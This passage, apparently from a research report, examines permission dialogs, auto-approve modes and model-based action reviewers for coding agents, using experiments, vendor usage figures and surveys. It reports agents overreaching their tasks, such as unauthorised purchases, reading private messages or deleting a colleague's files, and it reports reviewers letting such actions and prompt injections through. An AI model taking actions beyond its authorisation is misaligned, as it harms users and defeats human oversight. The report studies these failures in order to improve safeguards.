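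To pass the copied warning, users had to click "I Understand the Risks", which revealed a second button. Of those who clicked the first, 98% also clicked the second, so very few changed their minds between the two simple clicks. Every version of the copied warning had this extra step, so the experiment can't show whether a one-click version would have let more people through.

A more demanding step stops more people. The third step of the real Firefox warning was a separate dialog with technical details, and Akhawe and Felt found that about 15% of people turned back there.

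Many routes into auto-approve have a second step that is closer to the simple click. For example, someone who has already found the Full access switch in ChatGPT's settings will probably find the menu too.

### Safer behaviour without better understanding

If far fewer people accept a warning after a redesign, the vendor could be wrong to conclude that users now understand the risk, as Google's next redesign of the certificate warning shows.

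In *Improving SSL Warnings*, Felt, Ainslie and colleagues (2015) rewrote the warning in short, plain sentences. They also gave it a bright blue button for going back and hid the link for proceeding behind the word "Advanced". They tested users' understanding and behaviour separately.

Researchers tested understanding by showing people the text of one of five warnings and asking each person a single question about it, collecting 7,537 responses. One question asked whether ignoring the warning might let a hacker read the person's email or give the computer malware. The correct answer is email, because the danger is that someone could intercept the connection. With the old Chrome text, 37.7% answered correctly. With the new text, 49.2% did, about what people would get by guessing between the two answers. The new text didn't help people identify which of their data was at risk, and most thought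 everything listed was, including documents on their own computer.

To test behaviour, the researchers randomly assigned users of pre-release Chrome to different warnings, with 4,000 to 4,700 warnings for each version.

| Text | Appearance | Users who turned back |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

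The new text alone made a difference of 1.2 percentage points, and the new appearance added another 26. When Google released the grey version to everyone, the share who turned back rose from 37% to 62%, and was still 61% several months later. No version paired the old text with the new appearance, so the text may have contributed more in combination with the new appearance than it did alone. But most of the effect came from making one choice easier to see and select than the other.

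A vendor could probably reduce the use of bypass mode in the same way, by highlighting "Go back" and hiding "Continue". This may be worthwhile in itself, since fewer people would run agents without checks. But people who still chose bypass mode wouldn't necessarily understand the risk any better, and some of those who turned back might have been safe using it.

### Dialogs that make people read

To test whether a dialog deters people from accepting when it is dangerous but not when it is safe, researchers need to compare responses in both cases. *Your Attention Please* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2013) made this comparison with people who thought they were being paid to review online games.

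One of the game sites belonged to the researchers. In their first experiment, 2,277 people reached a dialog on that site that appeared to come from their own computer and asked to install a plug-in. The dialog listed the publisher as either Microsoft or "Miicr0s0ft", a misspelling that should have made people suspicious. In a second experiment, with 573 people, the game asked for permission either to store a website cookie or to access every file and folder on the computer.

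The researchers compared an ordinary dialog with versions designed to draw attention to the important line. One version highlighted the line and disabled the "accept" option for five or ten seconds. Another made people retype the line before they could accept.

| Dialog | Accepted when harmless | Accepted when suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in, ordinary dialog | 63% | 61% |
| Plug-in, highlight and five-second delay | 60% | 31% |
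| Plug-in, retyping | 60% | 32% |
| Permissions, ordinary dialog | 57% | 51% |
| Permissions, highlight and five-second delay | 36% | 27% |
| Permissions, highlight and ten-second delay | 24% | 19% |
| Permissions, retyping | 23% | 7% |

With the ordinary plug-in dialog, people installed software from the fake publisher almost as often as from the real one. Highlighting the publisher's name or making people retype it halved installations from the fake publisher and hardly affected those from the real one.

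The results for permissions are less encouraging. The special dialogs also made people less likely to accept the harmless request, and raising the delay from five to ten seconds reduced acceptances of the harmless request at least as much as acceptances of the suspicious one. This fits the opt-in model, in which extra waiting can lower uptake without improving selection. Only around 30 to 40 people saw each special dialog. Retyping was the only method that performed significantly better than the ordinary dialog, and only when the researchers excluded people who knew what they had accepted.

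Reading the important line didn't always stop people. In the plug-in experiment, the share who installed the fake software and couldn't identify its publisher fell from 51% to 8% with retyping, but another 24% installed it even though they could identify the publisher. In pilot tests, people who did this often said their antivirus software would protect them. Someone could likewise read a bypass warning carefully and still trust a backup that doesn't cover the files at risk.

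### Warnings that people have seen before

The first two experiments showed each person one dialog. In a third, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues paid 872 people to dismiss the same dialog repeatedly. One line in the dialog contained nothing useful at first. It later changed to an instruction to click "No" and finish early, after at least 22 repetitions for most participants.

With the ordinary dialog, 14% of people followed the instruction the first time it appeared. Printing the line in yellow on black, which had worked fairly well in the earlier experiments, raised this to 15%. With delays and required actions, between 44% and 74% of people responded immediately. Some of these people may have been looking for another option because the dialogs annoyed them, which would exaggerate the benefit.

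A follow-up, *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), added groups who saw the dialog fewer times to isolate the effect of repetition. With the ordinary dialog, more repetition cut the share who responded to the change to about a third. The two designs that made people interact with the changing text showed no such decline.

Claude Code normally shows its bypass warning once, so users have little chance to get used to it. They may see folder trust and approval prompts many times a week, though, and getting used to one message can make people less attentive to another.

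In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019) had 600 people sort pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs. After each picture, participants had to click through a routine message reporting their score. Half saw a security warning in place of the first routine message, and the others saw it after dismissing 14 of them.

A warning that asked for permission to see the user's location looked much like the routine message. People who had already dismissed the 14 messages had 2.6 times higher odds of accepting it, equivalent to a rise in acceptance from about 25% to 46%. For a warning about installing a browser extension, which looked somewhat similar to the routine message, the odds were 1.95 times higher, but the evidence for this increase was weaker. Repetition had no detectable effect on acceptance of two warnings that looked quite different from the routine message.

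Tiredness probably doesn't explain the result. Participants who saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a warning responded about as quickly at the end as at the beginning. However, they might have learned where to click, which would also help them click through a warning with a similar layout faster.

Vance and colleagues connect their result to Böhme and Köpsell's *Trained to Accept?* (2010), an earlier field experiment on consent dialogs. Böhme and Köpsell suggested that the habit of accepting licence agreements "seems to spill over" into decisions about safety and privacy, but they didn't test this directly, so the Batman experiment is better evidence for it.

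Habituation matters for bypass mode because the people who most want it have often dismissed many approval prompts. If the bypass dialog has the same layout and the same key for "yes" as those prompts, they will see it when they are least likely to read it. Habituation often fades after a break, so having to restart Claude Code might help slightly, although a restart takes only a few seconds.

Another remedy is to change how a repeated message looks. Vance worked with Bonnie Anderson and others on brain-imaging studies of how people's responses to security warnings decline with repetition. In a conference talk reported by the technology magazine CIO (2017), he advised making small but noticeable changes to alerts so that they are harder to ignore. Such changes would suit folder trust prompts better than a dialog that most people see once.

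### Technically skilled users

Bypass mode attracts programmers, so it would help to know whether technical people pay more attention to warnings. Akhawe and Felt couldn't measure technical skill directly, so they compared users of different operating systems and browser versions, assuming that Linux users and people who install experimental versions tend to be more skilled.

| Warning | Windows | Linux | Standard version | Nightly version |
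|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware, Firefox | 7.1% | 18.2% | 7.2% | 7.1% |
| Malware, Chrome | 23.5% | 13.9% | 23.2% | 54.8% |
| Phishing, Firefox | 8.9% | 34.8% | 9.1% | 25.9% |
| Phishing, Chrome | 17.9% | 31.0% | 18.0% | 20.4% |
| Certificate, Firefox | 32.5% | 58.7% | 32.2% (beta) | 43.0% |
| Certificate, Chrome | 71.1% | 64.2% | 70.2% | 74.0% |

The percentages are again the share of warnings that users clicked through. Linux users clicked through more often than Windows users for four of the six warnings, though the Firefox certificate figure for Linux comes from only 58 warnings. Users of the nightly version clicked through more often than other users for five of the six, sometimes by a wide margin.

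Some of this could be good judgement, since malware for Linux is relatively rare and Linux users have some reason to worry less about infected sites. But Linux offers no extra protection against phishing, and the difference between Linux and Windows users was most consistent for phishing warnings. Akhawe and Felt suggest that skilled users may be overconfident, curious about the blocked site or irritated by the warning.

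These results give no reason to expect people who click through a warning to be careful just because they are more likely to be technical. However, the browser data can't show whether those people had taken any precautions.

### Giving an agent permission in advance

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested agent permissions directly with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the 18 actions the assistant attempted, 11 were necessary for the tasks it had been given. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages. Yan calls these seven actions overreach.

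In one group, participants approved or refused every action. In a second, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. In a third, participants chose a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Rules set in advance |
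|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Approval prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Approved when prompted about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the model-review group, but that difference was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

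The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they set. Most of the overreaching actions therefore triggered approval prompts, and participants approved two thirds of those. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 themselves, and the other 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

Participants also approved actions they had earlier said they didn't want. Before the simulated day began, Yan asked them how the assistant should handle particular actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later got a prompt for the same overreach action, and in 24 of those cases they approved it.

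The experiment is weaker evidence about model review. Yan fixed the model's decisions beforehand, and the model referred all seven overreach actions to the participant, so it never approved one by mistake. Anthropic's early figures for auto mode suggest that a real classifier would miss some. The model spared participants eight prompts about harmless actions, but there is no sign that this made them more careful with the others. With only 18 actions, though, participants may not have had time to tire of prompts.

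An "allow" rule auto-approves one category of action, and participants only had to choose it from a list. They did so for just 10 of the 140 rules (7%). They made the choice before seeing any approval prompts, whereas developers who look for bypass mode have usually seen many. Demand for auto-approve may therefore depend heavily on when a tool offers it. Far fewer users could choose it at installation than in their fortieth approval prompt.

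Participants couldn't lose real money or files in this simulation, which may have made them more willing to give approval. An earlier browser study, reviewed by Akhawe and Felt, gives some reason to suspect this. In it, 36% of people logging in to their own bank accounts clicked through a warning, compared with 53% of all participants, many of whom were playing a role. Assignment in the simulation was also not fully random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group that set rules. The result was similar without these recruits.

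Yan assigned people to a permission system instead of letting them opt in, so the experiment can't show how a hurdle affects uptake. None of the experiments described here varies the hurdle before auto-approve. Wang and colleagues reviewed 59 papers on agent security and found only five about approving actions as an agent works, and very little about the practical limits of the people who approve them.

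### From browser warnings to auto-approve dialogs

Browser warnings interrupt people who didn't expect to make a security decision, such as someone following a link to a recipe, and may be their first sign of danger. By contrast, someone who types `--dangerously-skip-permissions` has already decided to take a risk, and the flag's name states the danger.

This difference should make people much more likely to accept an auto-approve dialog. Unrequested prompts can have very low acceptance rates. Engedy, Porter and colleagues (2021) report in *"Shhh...be Quiet!"* that Chrome users on desktop granted only 10% of websites' notification requests. The bypass dialog is more like the later steps of a browser warning, which people reach after choosing to continue. Between 2% and about 15% turned back at those steps.

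The comparison isn't exact. Declining bypass mode is easier than turning back from a browser warning, because the developer can still finish the task with approval prompts or auto mode, while the browser user can't visit the site. But developers also have more to gain by continuing, since accepting the dialog once can spare them prompts in every later session. A guess that 85% to 98% of people would accept seems reasonable, but only a vendor's own data could confirm it.

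If so few people turn back at the dialog, it can't do much to filter out those who don't understand the risk. Suppose 100 people reach it and 50 of them understand the risk. If 15 turn back, the best possible case is that all 15 are people who don't understand. That leaves 35 such people among the remaining 85, so their share falls from 50% to 41%. If only two people turn back, it falls to 49% at best.

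Some tools offer auto-approve to people who weren't looking for it, as Claude Code does with the auto mode option in its approval prompts. These people's decisions may depend more on the wording and on which answer is easiest to select, as users' decisions did with the redesigned Chrome warning.

A bypass dialog might better separate safe uses from dangerous ones if it gave users information they didn't already have. In Bravo-Lillo and colleagues' plug-in experiment, the special dialogs worked because they drew attention to a detail that distinguished a safe request from a dangerous one. The warnings that agent vendors describe contain the same general advice for someone working in an empty container and someone whose laptop holds the login keys to a company's servers. A tool could instead check what the agent would be able to reach, list the most sensitive items and ask the user to retype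 one of them. The laptop user might then see the keys on the list, while the container user would see little to worry about.

Some people with good reasons to continue would probably also give up, as some did when they had to retype a harmless permission. Users who copied someone else's settings file might never see the dialog.

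## Usage data from deployed agents

Only vendors can see how often people turn on auto-approve in their own work, though experiments can show how people respond to a dialog. Anthropic has published the most detailed usage figures, from a study of Claude Code users before auto mode existed.

### Auto-approve and experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers interactive sessions by people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and groups the sessions by how many each user had run. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, with no manual approval, about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

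The study came out in February 2026, the month before Anthropic launched auto mode. New users started in Manual mode, so full auto-approve then probably meant bypass mode in most cases. The chart would look very different now, because auto mode lets most new users work without prompts from their first session.

Beginners used auto-approve in about one in five of their early sessions, which is a lot for a mode that Anthropic reserves for isolated environments. Claude Code's hurdles evidently didn't stop beginners from using it, though a few who used it often could account for many of those sessions.

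The users at the other end of the chart are unusually active. Even someone who signed up on the first eligible day had only 152 days before the study came out, so they would have needed to average almost five sessions a day to reach 750.

### Why the share could rise without anyone changing

Anthropic thinks the gradual rise suggests "a steady accumulation of trust", but adds that some users may just have set up the tool the way they like it. It's also possible that nobody changed their habits.

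Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and 80 never do. Many lose interest over the following months, leaving 16 of the first group and 24 of the second. Auto-approvers are now 16 of 40 users, so their share has risen from 20% to 40%.

For this to explain the whole rise, auto-approvers would have to be about 2.7 times as likely as the others to keep using the tool. That is a big difference, but people who dislike prompts and never turn them off have a good reason to quit. Auto-approve also makes it easier to run many sessions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who usually has three or four sessions open at once in auto mode. A user like that reaches 750 sessions much sooner than someone who has to answer every prompt.

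The same curve could arise without any learning if users tend to keep a setting once they have saved it. Someone who makes bypass mode their default in a moment of frustration may never change it back. If each user who had not yet switched had a 1 in 2,400 chance of switching permanently in any session, the share would rise from 20% to 40% over 700 sessions.

Some users probably learned what Claude Code could be trusted with. The models also improved in the months between a user's first session and their 750th. The published averages can't separate these causes. They also provide little evidence about the effect of friction, because everyone in the study faced much the same hurdles.

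### What interruptions suggest

Users can also supervise an agent by stopping it while it works. Anthropic's study measured how often users did this per turn, which is the work the agent does after one request. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted it in about 9%.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to watching the agent work and stepping in when needed. If so, at least some people who turn on auto-approve are still paying attention, which counts against the idea that they are merely persistent.

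However, Anthropic reports the two trends separately, so the extra interruptions may come from experienced users who stayed in Manual mode. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Switching to auto-approve could also raise the count even if users don't object more often, because a user who would have answered "no" to a prompt has to interrupt instead.

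Users mostly interrupt agents for mundane reasons. When Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five most common reasons, although some corrections may have stopped one.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs, shows no similar rise. Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, and the rate stayed stable over the months of the study. It was also similar whether the agent wrote all the committed code or none of it. Baumann and colleagues didn't group users by experience or approval mode, so these results don't contradict Anthropic's, but they give no sign that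 people watch more closely when they delegate more.

These developers were much more likely to object after the agent had finished. They corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of requests. Objecting afterward works well for a bug in the code, which the agent can fix on the next turn, but it comes too late to prevent the deletion of a database.

Interruption data also doesn't cover most of what makes a user informed, such as whether they have a backup or have kept passwords out of the agent's reach. Anthropic did look for safeguards in agents that businesses and developers built on its models. About 80% of those agents' tool calls appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Anthropic treats the 80% as an upper bound, and neither figure describes Claude Code users in bypass mode.

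### Expertise and autonomy

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) comes closer to measuring what users know. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them.

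Each request in a typical expert session set off about 12 actions, compared with five in a novice session. Much of this gap reflects differences in who the users were and what they were doing. After Anthropic adjusted for the type and value of the task, the user's occupation, the month and the model, each step up the expertise scale added about 9% more actions per request. Over the four steps from novice to expert, that compounds to roughly 41%, compared with an unadjusted gap of 140%.

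Experts seem to give the agent more to do at a time, but this doesn't necessarily mean they let it act without approval. A user can make one detailed request and then approve all 12 actions by hand. The study doesn't report which approval modes experts chose.

Experts might want auto-approve more than novices do because, if every action needed approval, they would face more than twice as many prompts per request. They might therefore turn on bypass mode to save time, even if they understood its risks no better than novices.

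People who are expert at a task may also not know what the agent has permission to do. For example, an accountant may know exactly how a reconciliation script should behave without realising that the agent can read the login keys stored on the same laptop.

### Demand for fewer prompts

Anthropic reported in its account of building auto mode that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 its figure was 97%. Even at 93%, only seven of every 100 prompts change what the agent does, so it's easy to see why people want fewer of them. A high approval rate doesn't show that users are careless, since most of the commands were probably harmless, or that they would give up the chance to refuse the other seven.

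Users are more selective when a decision seems to matter. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created a rule that approved some shell commands in advance, which removed the prompts for those commands. That share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of the rules approve any Python or Node program, which comes close to approving everything, because an agent can write a program to do almost anything.

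Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a sizable minority of OpenAI staff let Codex run every command beginning with "python" outside the sandbox. One person's settings always allowed Codex to launch another copy of itself with `--yolo`.

Saved approvals make it harder to count auto-approve users, because someone who never opens bypass mode or sees its warning can still end up with nearly as much approved automatically by saving approvals one at a time.

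### An easier alternative

In the opt-in model, a model-reviewed mode reduces the demand for bypass mode. It also makes Manual mode feel more tedious by comparison.

Trębacz and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often in Auto-review mode than in manual approval mode. In their illustration of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, the sandbox handled 9,280 without review. The other 720 would have interrupted the user in manual mode, but the reviewing agent approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found another way forward after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. Switching from Auto-review to Full access would have prevented only those three interruptions.

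By that time, Auto-review accounted for most of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) that OpenAI's staff used in the Codex desktop app. The token share probably overstates the share of staff who used it, because an agent that runs for hours uses far more tokens than one that keeps stopping for approval.

Interruptions have dropped similarly in Claude Code. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between them than under the previous default.

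Anthropic reported in August 2026 that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions still started in bypass mode, months after auto mode launched. Some users may have saved the setting and never revisited it, and others may have been working in containers, as Anthropic advises. The figure doesn't show whether auto mode reduced use of bypass mode, because Anthropic hasn't published the same measure from before the launch. The earlier 20% and 40% figures cover only newer accounts at particular levels of experience.

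### How accurate the reviewers are

The vendors' own tests give fairly low error rates.

| Reviewer | Test | Harmful actions let through | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode, at launch in March 2026 | 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised | 17% | Not tested |
| Claude Code auto mode, at launch | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | Not tested |
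| Claude Code auto mode, at launch | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Not tested | 0.4% |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic cases of overreach | 9.7% | Not tested |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7%, or 9.8% counting deletion and tampering | Not tested |
| Codex Auto-review, April 2026 | Real requests from OpenAI's staff that users had approved | Not tested | 0.9% |

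At launch, when auto mode's classifier wrongly allowed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but incorrectly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat a request to "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed code change) as permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

Anthropic later compared auto mode with human reviewers. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, and partway through each session the prompt on the screen showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

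That is a poor result for manual approval, although the testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage anything of theirs. The comparison also doesn't measure how many harmless commands either side would have refused.

The models did much worse in an independent test of subtler mistakes. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The tools' reviewer models approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the task's limits. Claude Code's reviewer blocked 46% of these actions but also 37% of the permitted ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

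Some would call this test unfairly hard, because 132 of the 143 actions beyond the limits broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets, without saying that it should delete only the user's own. The agent tried to delete a colleague's files, and the reviewer allowed it. Yang and colleagues then added the missing rules to the requests and had the reviewers judge the same actions again.

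| Reviewer | Forbidden actions approved: original request | Forbidden actions approved: limits stated | Permitted actions blocked: original request | Permitted actions blocked: limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The exact percentages are uncertain, especially for Claude Code, which had only 24 forbidden actions, but the improvement is large for all three agents. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, none attempted a forbidden action in 384 runs.

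The user's knowledge therefore still matters under model review. Someone who tells the agent that a folder also holds a colleague's files gets much better protection than someone who switches on the same mode and types "clean up the old experiments".

### Bypass users or manual users

Whether a model-reviewed mode improves safety depends partly on who switches to it, since bypass users have more to gain than careful manual users.

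Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who were skipping permission checks, and some customers had been doing that before they switched. Vorwerck quotes Chad Kunsman, an engineer at the payroll company Gusto, who wanted the pace of bypass mode with less exposure to prompt injection. Nuro, however, considered skipping permissions too dangerous to allow, and its engineers were tired of approving commands by hand. Garner Health had been maintaining lists of approved commands. Anthropic chose these customers to promote auto mode, so their accounts can't show whether it is more common to switch from skipping checks or from stricter controls.

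Vendors' promotion of these modes probably draws more people from manual approval than from bypassing approval altogether. When Anthropic made auto mode the default on August 14, 2026, the change affected people who had never chosen a starting mode, most of whom would otherwise have started in Manual mode. Anyone who launched Claude Code with the bypass flag could carry on as before.

Cursor also promoted Auto-review to people who still saw approval prompts. In June 2026, Paul_Boudreaux complained in *Run mode not respected* that Cursor had added a pre-ticked "Enable Auto-review" box to the prompt. Clicking "Run" without unticking the box approved the command and also changed the user's approval mode for future sessions. A Cursor employee called the box "an intentional nudge" and accepted that it wasn't clear enough about consent. Another user, in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, thought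 Cursor was failing to save their settings.

With the Cursor box, users have to make an effort to avoid opting in. Cursor justifies Auto-review partly on the grounds that people stop reading repeated prompts carefully, and those people are the most likely to miss the box and opt in without noticing.

OpenAI's internal adoption of Auto-review is also hard to attribute to former bypass users. The company now forbids its staff to use Full access, so their main alternative to Auto-review is approving requests by hand. If the ban predates Auto-review, few staff can have switched to it directly from Full access.

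### What a before-and-after comparison would need

The most direct way to measure a hurdle's effect is to compare uptake before and after a vendor adds or removes it. Microsoft and OpenAI each added a warning in the autumn of 2025, and Cursor introduced its ticked box in 2026, but none of the three appears to have published uptake figures from before and after the change.

Usage totals from before and after a vendor adds a dialog wouldn't be enough to show the dialog's effect, because agents and their users change so quickly. Anthropic reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If a vendor had added a dialog in January and seen bypass mode's share fall, new users, not the dialog, might have caused the drop.

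A vendor can deal with this by randomly assigning users to the old or new version over the same period. The test should include only people who haven't accepted the warning before, since a saved acceptance would hide the new version from them. It wouldn't have to be large. If 5% of people turn back at the old dialog and 10% at the new one, about 430 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

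Without random assignment, a vendor could use a gradual rollout to estimate the effect of a new default. Anthropic changed the default on individual and team plans first, while auto mode remained opt-in for enterprise customers. Suppose bypass mode's share of sessions fell from 25% to 15% on the first group of plans and from 25% to 22% on enterprise plans over the same weeks. The new default would account for about seven points of the first group's 10-point fall if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. That is a strong assumption, because enterprise users have administrators who can forbid bypass mode.

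The vendor would also have to track what people do after they decline bypass mode. Using auto mode instead is safer, but using a saved rule that approves every shell command is not. People who switch to another company's tool would disappear from the data.

To learn which users turn on bypass mode, as well as how many, the vendor could survey a random sample of those who request it before showing them the dialog. It might ask whether the agent would stop before uploading a file from outside the project, then compare the answers of users who continued with those of users who turned back.

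## Surveys, interviews and incident reports

Usage data show how often people turn on auto-approve, but not what they knew when they did it. Researchers can ask them, but people may misremember or overstate how careful they were. Incident reports cover cases that went wrong, and a few contain enough detail to work out what the user had agreed to.

### What users say they understand

Salerno and colleagues held their 18 interviews between June and August 2026, then based their survey on the recurring answers. Only 107 of the 115 respondents answered the questions about permissions, because the other eight said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

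Of the respondents, 73.0% claimed to understand their agents fully, 24.3% said they partly understood them, and 0.9% said they didn't understand them at all. By contrast, nearly half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding.

Some of this gap could be chance, since there were only 18 interviewees, but how people were asked probably matters too. Survey respondents only tick a box, while interviewees have to explain their answers and may face follow-up questions. Two of the interviewees might have ticked "full" on a form, but their explanations showed gaps in their understanding. One knew the basic principles of machine learning but was unsure what VS Code was doing in the background, and the other understood only the output and whatever else was visible.

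Someone who accurately answers "full" isn't necessarily an informed user. People mostly learn what an agent does by checking its work. Of the respondents, 73.9% review its changes by hand, and 67.0% read its logs or reasoning. They could understand everything the agent has done and still not know what it is able to delete.

### How carefully people approve actions

The 107 people who answered the permission questions could tick several statements.

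| Statement | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Refuses blanket permission and wants to be asked each time | 22.4% |
| Lets the agent run with little active monitoring | 40.2% |
| Is more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |

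People outside the 22.4% who refuse blanket permission don't necessarily want bypass mode. Many may approve some kinds of action in advance and keep the prompts for the rest, as several interviewees did.

In a separate question, 75 people (70.1%) said they paid close attention to permissions. Only 51 had said they read requests carefully, so at least 24 said they paid close attention but did not report reading carefully. Some may look only at the file name or the command. Fewer than 51 may actually read carefully, since the paid testers in Anthropic's study refused few dangerous commands.

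Four interviewees resemble either the informed or the persistent user, though all four would look the same in a usage chart, as people who had stopped checking. Three paid less attention to requests when they worked in a controlled environment, because they relied on the sandbox. The fourth complained about having to click something every ten seconds, described their way of supervising the agent as "just cross[ing] my fingers", and sometimes went straight to bypassing permissions.

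Time pressure also leads people to stop checking. One interviewee described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read any of it. This person already knew what careful review involved, so a better-worded warning probably wouldn't have changed much.

Salerno and colleagues recruited through their own contacts, social media and Reddit communities about software and agents, and did not pay participants. People with strong opinions about permissions were probably more likely to volunteer. The survey collected too little background information to compare respondents by tool or seniority. The question that ended the survey early for eight people may also have removed some of the most relevant respondents, since someone who turned on bypass mode in their first session might never have noticed a permission request.

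### Knowing about the risk

In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents to see whether people who were more aware of the risk were also more careful, which would make warnings more likely to work. They asked how often people approved seven types of action without close review, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords.

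Overall, 64% often approved at least one type without close review. The share was 70% among people who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who knew of none.

In Wu and colleagues' survey, people who had heard about incidents tended to approve more actions. Heavy use might explain both, but the gap remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Careless approval may also lead to incidents, which people then know about because they caused them. The survey can't separate these explanations.

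However, the question about awareness was broad. It covered problems such as passwords written into generated code, and a user can know about those without knowing what an agent can delete. The result therefore counts more against general warnings that agents can be dangerous than against a specific warning about the files on the user's machine.

Approving a familiar command without close review can be sensible, and it is different from turning the prompts off. Of the 64 auto-approve users surveyed for *Cuckoo Attack* (2025), 49 understood the risks of letting agents act on their own, and most said they would keep doing so. If those answers are accurate, many auto-approve users have accepted a risk they understand at least in general terms.

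Wu and colleagues had more control over their sample than Salerno and colleagues did, but still relied on volunteers. They offered $6 and received 583 submissions, of which they kept 203 after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. In five submissions, the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. The survey ran in August and September 2026, just as Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code, which 79% of the respondents used. Some may have been describing their habits with a tool that had recently started showing them fewer approval prompts.

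### The case for bypass mode

Some experienced users choose bypass mode because they think it is safer. Fisher argues this in *--dangerously-skip-permissions is the only safe mode*, drawing on experience as a founding engineer at the software company Granola.

Fisher's argument starts with Manual mode. Claude asks to write a script, and the user approves. It asks to run the script, which looks fine, so the user approves again. The script has a bug, so Claude fixes it and asks to run it once more. After a handful of these requests, the user approves new ones because the earlier ones were harmless. The user is then effectively in bypass mode, but still has to sit at the keyboard to approve each request.

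Fisher proposes treating agents the way companies treat new employees. A new employee can run any script without someone reading it first, and the company limits the damage by controlling which services and files the employee's account can reach. Agents would likewise have their own limited credentials and could run anything without prior review.

Fisher then compares two colleagues. Bob approves each action, and Alice uses bypass mode. Fisher is more nervous about Bob, because Bob's reluctance to use bypass mode suggests that his machine holds credentials he wouldn't trust Claude with. Fisher thinks Bob will eventually approve something he shouldn't.

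The first half of this argument is strong. Experiments on habituation and Anthropic's own tests suggest that repeated approval wears people down, while a credential that can't delete the production database works as well on the hundredth request as on the first. Isolation also appears to matter to most of Salerno and colleagues' respondents, since 82.2% are more willing to grant permission when they have it.

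The second half depends on who Alice is. Fisher writes that bypass mode "forces you" to set up proper access controls. However, Claude Code will start in that mode on an ordinary laptop account, whatever credentials are on the machine. Bypass mode makes limited credentials more important but doesn't require anyone to create them. Fisher may know several people like Alice who have done this work, but others may use bypass mode because they are tired of the prompts.

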